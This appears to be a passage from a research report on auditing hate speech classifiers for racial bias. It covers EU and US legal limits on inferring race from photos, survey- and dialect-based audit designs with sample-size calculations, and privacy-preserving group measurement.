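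But a hate speech audit does classify individuals before it produces totals. It gives each photo a race label and links that label to the author's posts. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* note that categorisation can be done purely for statistics, without aiming to identify people. The argument based on totals therefore looks weak, though neither the guidelines nor the German guide is binding, and the Court of Justice would make the final decision on what the law means.

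A better argument relies on an exception for labelling or filtering "lawfully acquired biometric datasets, such as images". Freshfields explains that the exception is meant to allow work that prevents bias or makes data more representative. One official example is labelling data so that a recruitment algorithm doesn't disadvantage an ethnic group. An auditor who labels authors' photos to detect bias has a similar purpose. However, the examples mostly concern images or other biometric data that an AI system itself uses, and a hate speech classifier never sees the author's photo. The auditor would also have to show that collecting the photos was lawful.

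The Act also exempts AI systems built and used solely for scientific research. A model that a university trains for its own study could qualify, but a commercial face analysis service could not, because its maker sells it for other purposes. Another exemption covers testing AI systems before they reach the market. It could help a developer test an unreleased classifier, but not an outsider auditing a classifier that a platform already uses.

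Systems that infer sensitive traits from biometric data but fall outside the ban generally count as "high-risk" and are subject to further duties. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that recent amendments postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028.

### New permission to use sensitive data against bias

The same amendments made it easier to use sensitive data in bias audits. The AI Act originally allowed only providers of high-risk systems to do this. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* replaced that rule with Article 4a, which also covers providers of other AI systems and organisations that use them. The change took effect on July 27, 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

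A platform that runs a hate speech classifier could now rely on Article 4a to check it for racial bias. A university might qualify if it runs a copy of the classifier itself, but probably not if it only studies the platform's decisions from outside. The processing has to be strictly necessary, a limit that EU data protection bodies had asked lawmakers to keep, as the National Law Review reported. The main conditions are:

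- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't do the job.
- The organisation protects the data, for example by replacing names with codes, and controls who sees them.
- No other party receives the sensitive data or has access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

An audit would break the third condition if it had an outside company label race and then published the labels with the tweets. Article 4a also covers only data protection, and its text does not lift the ban on inferring race from faces.

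### American law and platform rules

In the United States, biometric privacy depends largely on state law. The best-known statute, Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, requires private organisations to get written permission before they collect a scan of someone's face geometry. Software that measures the face in a photograph may create such a scan, although the photograph itself doesn't count as one. People can sue for $1,000 per negligent violation or $5,000 per reckless or intentional one. A 2024 amendment limits each person to one award for repeated collection by the same method.

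The law exempts state and local government agencies, including public universities, and courts have also exempted some private universities as financial institutions. The company that analyses the photos may not be exempt, but it might argue that its measurements can't identify anyone. A federal appeals court accepted that argument in *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a case about the face data of people who didn't use Facebook.

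Platform terms are a separate constraint. When Wood-Doughty and colleagues released their data, Twitter's developer terms prohibited efforts to "target, segment, or profile individuals" by race, but explicitly permitted aggregated analysis. X, as Twitter is now called, has since changed its terms, so an auditor can't rely on that permission today and needs to check whether X allows the inference and the downloading of photos.

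### A university with 10,000 profile photos

If a university in the EU wants to audit a platform's classifier using the profile photos of 10,000 authors, its legal position depends on what it infers about those authors and how.

| Method | AI Act ban on inferring race | Sensitive data under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Gender and age from photos | Doesn't apply | Usually not |
| Race from photos, using a commercial service | May apply | Yes |
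| Race from photos, using a model built only for this research | Probably doesn't apply | Yes |
| Race from names or profile descriptions | Doesn't apply | Yes |

The research model is the safer way to use photos to infer race. The university would still need a research exception under the GDPR and would probably have to formally assess the risks to the authors. It would also have to inform them, unless it could show that contacting so many people would take disproportionate effort.

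The university could avoid giving the photos to a company by running the model on its own computers. This matters because most of the photos are useless for the audit. At the rates Jung and colleagues found on Twitter, a commercial service would receive about 6,920 photos in which it couldn't find exactly one face. About 470 of the others might show someone other than the account holder, so the university could also be guessing the race of people who had posted nothing.

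If a private American university without an exemption ran the same project, the Illinois law could make it expensive. The software would detect a face in about 3,460 photos. If 4% of those showed someone from Illinois, roughly 140 people would be affected, and potential damages would be about $140,000 at the lower rate of $1,000 per person.

In either country, the university could store the labels separately from the account names, calculate the error rates and then delete the individual labels. It could publish rates for groups large enough that nobody could identify a member. It shouldn't publish the tweets beside the race labels, because searching for the wording could reveal who wrote them.

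## How can an audit avoid guessing each author's group?

An auditor can ask authors which demographic group they belong to, test how a classifier treats a dialect, or write test posts that have no real author. Only asking authors can show how often a classifier wrongly flags posts by members of a group, such as Black authors. About 130 authors in each group, with ten harmless posts each, can be enough to detect a 5-percentage-point gap in false positive rates (FPRs).

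### Choosing a label that fits the question

| Question | Label to use | Where to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the classifier wrongly flag a community's members more often? | Self-identified group | A survey of authors |
| Do users report some people's posts more often? | Perceived group | Observers who see the same profile as users |
| Does the classifier penalise a way of writing? | Dialect | Speakers of the dialect, or paired posts |
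| Does the classifier penalise mentions of a group? | Group mentioned | Template sentences |

Perceived groups suit an audit of bias in user reporting because users can react to an author's name and photo. Jiménez-Durán (2021), in *The Economics of Content Moderation*, found in a field experiment that reporting a post for hateful conduct made Twitter more likely to remove it. If users are quicker to report people they take for Black, those people will lose more posts even if the classifier is fair. Self-identified race would be the wrong label here because a Black author whom everyone takes for white would escape this bias.

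### Asking authors who they are

In a consented survey, participants state their race, gender and age and name their account. The auditor collects their public posts, has annotators decide which are harmless, and runs the classifier on those. Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar built their Twitter dataset this way. Paying $3 to each of the 4,130 people who gave their race would have cost about $12,400. Other academics can apply for the account numbers and race labels, so one survey can serve several audits. Sap and colleagues, for example, used the dataset to test their classifiers on posts by self-identified Black and white authors.

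The method misses people who won't share their accounts. LinkedIn's voluntary survey, which about 6% of its American members have answered, has the same problem. In *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, Osoba, He and colleagues (2026) report that the company tried to correct statistically for who responds. The corrected estimates showed the correct direction of bias, but their size was hard to calibrate.

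Public posts are also an incomplete record, because the platform has deleted some of them. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 15% of Black authors' harmless posts and 10% of white authors', and the platform has deleted two-thirds of the wrongly flagged posts. An auditor who runs the same classifier on the remaining posts will measure FPRs of 5.6% and 3.6%. The gap shrinks from 5 points to 2, even though every race label is correct.

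### Asking about removed posts

Users often know about posts that outsiders can no longer see. Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021), in *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*, asked 909 Americans whether a platform had taken down their content or account in the past year for reasons they disagreed with. The researchers recruited extra trans people, people of colour and conservatives.

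| Group | Had content removed | Had an account removed |
|---|---|---|
| Transgender | 46% | 19% |
| Cisgender | 26% | 10% |
| Conservative | 34% | 21% |
| Moderate | 25% | 10% |

Black participants lost accounts more often than white ones (16% compared with 10%), but the two groups didn't differ significantly in how often they lost content.

These percentages aren't false positive rates. They count people rather than posts, so a group that posts more will tend to report more removals. They also include justified removals and removals for reasons other than hate speech, such as nudity and misinformation. In a follow-up survey, Haimson and colleagues found that conservatives' removed posts often broke the rules, while trans and Black participants more often described posts that followed the rules or fell into a grey area. The researchers relied on participants' memories and couldn't check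 the posts.

Data donation could fix that last problem. Participants would download their own account records, including any removed posts and removal notices, and give them to the auditor along with their self-identified group. Annotators could judge whether each removed post was harmless. The auditor would also need the harmless posts that stayed up, because the FPR is the share of all harmless posts that were removed. This method would work only on platforms whose downloads include removed posts, and no published audit of hate speech moderation seems to have used donated removal records yet.

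Donors may not be typical either. *Examining (Political) Content Consumption on Facebook Through Data Donation* (2024) describes earlier research in which people were more likely to donate their data if they trusted the researchers and distrusted Facebook. Someone whose posts Facebook has wrongly removed has reason to distrust it, so donated data could overstate removals. If this effect were stronger in one group than another, the measured gap between groups would also be wrong.

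### How many authors and posts are enough?

Suppose the true FPRs are 15% and 10%, and the auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. If every post came from a different author, the standard formula for the number of harmless posts in each group would be

n = 7.84 × [F_1(1 − F_1) + F_2(1 − F_2)] / (F_1 − F_2)²

Here F_1 and F_2 are the two FPRs, and 7.84 comes from the chosen significance level and chance of detection. The result is about 680 posts per group.

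Several posts by one author give the auditor less information than the same number by different authors, because the classifier may flag many posts by someone who swears a lot. To allow for this, the auditor multiplies n by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of harmless posts per author and r is the correlation between the classifier's decisions on posts by the same author. The correlation is 0 if two posts by the same author are no more likely to get the same decision than two posts by different authors, and 1 if the classifier flags either all of an author's posts or none.

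| Harmless posts per author | Authors per group, r = 0.1 | Posts per group, r = 0.1 | Authors per group, r = 0.3 | Posts per group, r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 680 | 680 | 680 | 680 |
| 10 | 130 | 1,300 | 250 | 2,500 |
| 50 | 80 | 4,000 | 215 | 10,700 |

The two values of r are guesses, and an auditor should estimate r from a small pilot. Going from one post per author to ten greatly reduces the number of authors to recruit, but going from ten to fifty mostly adds annotation work. Even with unlimited posts per author, the audit would need about 70 authors per group if r is 0.1 and about 205 if it is 0.3. It would also need more authors if error rates were higher. For example, it would need about 210 per group if the FPRs were 25% and 20%, with ten posts per author and an r of 0.1.

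At $3 each, 260 participants would cost $780. Finding 2,600 harmless posts would probably cost more, because annotators also have to read the hateful ones. The annotators should include people who know the authors' dialect. Otherwise, labeling mistakes could hide the gap.

By this calculation, existing surveys are large enough for some comparisons. With ten harmless posts from each of the 374 African American and 3,182 white participants that Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar recruited, an audit could detect a gap of about 2 to 3 points. For the 140 Asian participants, the gap would have to be about 4 to 5 points. Combinations of groups are harder to compare because fewer participants belong to them. In Haimson and colleagues' first survey, only 19 of the 909 people were both Black and transgender.

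### Asking speakers and community members

When an audit is about language, the auditor can ask speakers of African American English (AAE) whether a post is in AAE and whether it is harmless. This avoids relying on a dialect model, but it doesn't reveal the author's race.

*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) collected judgments of 300 posts, 100 each containing the n-word, an anti-gay slur or a sexist insult. At least five members of the community targeted by the slur judged each post. For one question, they assumed that the author belonged to their community and judged whether the slur was reclaimed. Because the question specifies the author's group, the auditor doesn't have to guess it.

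That assumption may change the answers considerably. Across the whole corpus, annotators called the posts derogatory in 58.5% of their labels. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, used the answers to the "suppose" question and counted about 59% of the posts as reclaimed. The difference in wording is the most likely explanation, though one paper counts labels and the other counts posts. Community members also disagreed with one another, and a majority vote hides some of that disagreement.

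Chance and Chang used the corpus to test four moderation systems, four general-purpose language models and Perspective, an older toxicity-scoring service. For the n-word, nearly every system agreed with the annotators less often than expected by chance. WildGuard, an open moderation model, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful. Google's ShieldGemma takes its policy from the prompt, so the researchers added a sentence saying that reclaimed language isn't a violation. This lowered its average score by 0.13 for reclaimed posts but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so some of the apparent improvement came from a general drop in scores.

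These results probably overstate how often the systems fail on ordinary posts. Nearly half of the corpus comes from DynaHate, which was designed to fool hate speech classifiers, and WildGuard was built mainly to screen conversations with chatbots. The general-purpose models, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are also old. The weak results for the n-word still suggest that the systems misclassify language reclaimed in Black communities, but the test doesn't measure how many posts by Black authors get removed.

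### The same post in two dialects

An auditor can compare how often the classifier flags each version of a harmless post written in two dialects. Both versions have the same meaning, so the comparison isolates the effect of dialect. Kim and colleagues tested image-generator filters this way.

Pairing also reduces the number of posts needed. Suppose a classifier flags only the AAE version in 7% of harmless pairs, only the standard version in 2%, and both in 8%. The FPRs are then 15% for AAE and 10% for the standard version, as in the earlier calculation. The audit would need about 280 pairs instead of 680 unpaired posts in each dialect, because differences in topic no longer add noise.

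The difficulty is writing believable pairs. Kim and colleagues' machine translations into AAE were sometimes stilted. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) instead started with real AAE tweets from Blodgett and colleagues' collection and used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to translate them into standard English. Three native AAE speakers checked that the translations were faithful and the originals natural. All six open language models in the study preferred standard English, even when the user wrote in AAE.

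That study measured the models' preferences, not their moderation decisions, but an auditor could run the harmless pairs through a hate speech classifier. The result would apply only to the kind of AAE in the corpus. A dialect model selected the tweets, so the corpus may favour the most distinctive wording. Three speakers also can't represent every region where people use AAE.

### Templates and live tests

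Templates are the cheapest option. Hartmann and colleagues created 25,738 pairs by taking sentences such as those of Dixon and colleagues and replacing words for marginalised groups with words for dominant ones. Scoring both sentences in each pair takes about 51,000 requests. At the prices and limits of the time, that would have cost about $21 with Microsoft's service. Perspective was free but allowed only one request a second, so the scoring would have taken about 14 hours.

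In one set of template tests, terms for gay people raised the hate score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, a clear sign of target bias rather than author bias. The short, tidy template sentences may also miss errors that occur in real conversation, so templates work best as a quick check after each update to a classifier.

An auditor can also send test posts through a live platform from accounts the auditor controls, so nobody has to guess who wrote them. For *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, researchers set up Twitch channels that only they could see, turned the AutoMod filter to its strictest setting and posted more than 107,000 comments from existing datasets. In a separate case study, AutoMod blocked up to 89.5% of harmless examples that used sensitive words to teach or to empower.

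Of the 43 platforms the researchers looked at, only Twitch and Reddit had both the closed spaces and the moderation tools suitable for such a test. Twitch repeatedly banned their bots, probably because its fraud protection wrongly flagged them as abuse, and the researchers eventually created 30 developer accounts.

### Measuring gaps without seeing anyone's label

A platform can compare groups without letting any one team see a user's race next to the classifier's decision about that user. LinkedIn does this for its ranking systems. One team holds the race data, and a product team holds the outcomes. In a hate speech audit, the outcome for each harmless post would be 1 if the classifier flagged it and 0 if it didn't. Osoba and colleagues describe these steps:

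1. The race team adds noise to the survey answers. It leaves each answer unchanged with a probability of 94.7% and otherwise replaces it with one of the five other categories. For other members, it calculates race probabilities from surname and location. It also alters very high probabilities so that nobody can tell which records came from the survey.
2. Each team encrypts its member numbers with its own secret key, and the race team encrypts its probabilities as well. The teams exchange lists and encrypt each other's member numbers again. The order of the two keys makes no difference, so a member on both lists ends up with the same code. The product team shuffles the race team's list before returning it.
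3. The race team matches the two lists by these codes and then deletes the codes. It now has race probabilities next to encrypted outcomes but can't tell whose they are.
4. The race team multiplies each encrypted outcome by the race probabilities and adds up the results for each group. The encryption allows this arithmetic without revealing the outcomes.
5. The race team multiplies each group's two totals, the weighted outcomes and the weights, by the same random number. The product team decrypts both and divides one by the other. The random number cancels out, leaving only the group's rate.

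In a test on artificial data with known answers, the encrypted calculation was accurate to within 0.0003. The hardest part was finding bugs that appeared only when the two teams' programs interacted. Testing cost at least ten times as much as for a comparable program run by one team.

LinkedIn has published results for two systems. For a system that ranks members, it compared Black, Hispanic and Native American members with everyone else and found no significant bias in the top six positions. For a system that recommends items to members, recommendation quality didn't differ significantly among six racial groups, but every group's score was below 80% of the score for the full test data. Osoba and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the measurement left out people abroad and in some American states, so its results may not apply to all members.

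These findings are only mild evidence of fairness. The system still guesses race for most members, and the researchers acknowledge that vague probabilities push measured gaps towards zero. LinkedIn also reports a disparity only when the groups' confidence intervals don't overlap. For two equally precise estimates, this rule requires a gap about 1.4 times as large as an ordinary significance test does.

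The same system can calculate a false positive measure, but the formula as written divides wrong flags by all of a group's cases, including those the classifier should flag. A hate speech audit needs the FPR, which divides wrong flags by harmless posts only. Under the system's formula, a group that posts more hate would appear to have a lower rate of wrong flags. A platform could fix this by entering only harmless posts.

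It could also enter only survey answers, as Meta planned for its own encrypted system. LinkedIn considered its 6% too sparse for general use, but 6% of a large platform's users would be far more than the few hundred people needed for a single FPR comparison. The bigger problem would be that people who answer differ from those who don't.

### What platforms let outsiders see

Outside researchers can't run such a system. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain each moderation decision, and a public database collects these explanations. According to *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (2025), the records don't identify the posts, so researchers can't read the removed posts or judge whether they were harmless. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026), an audit of moderation during an election, still relied on this database.

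A better route is Article 40 of the Act, which lets approved researchers request data from the platform itself to study what the Act calls "systemic risks". *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) described the detailed rules while they were still under consultation, and they took effect in October 2025. The platform can't supply race labels it doesn't have, but a researcher could survey authors, get their consent, and request the moderation records for their accounts. That would link authors' self-identified groups to their removed posts without relying on participants' memories.

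Jigsaw is retiring Perspective, the classifier on which much of the earlier research depended. Chance and Chang describe platforms turning to language models instead. Some of these models, including ShieldGemma and WildGuard, are free to download, so an auditor can run them, without asking a platform, on any set of posts used with consent. But the results may differ from those of a platform that uses its own policy text or threshold.
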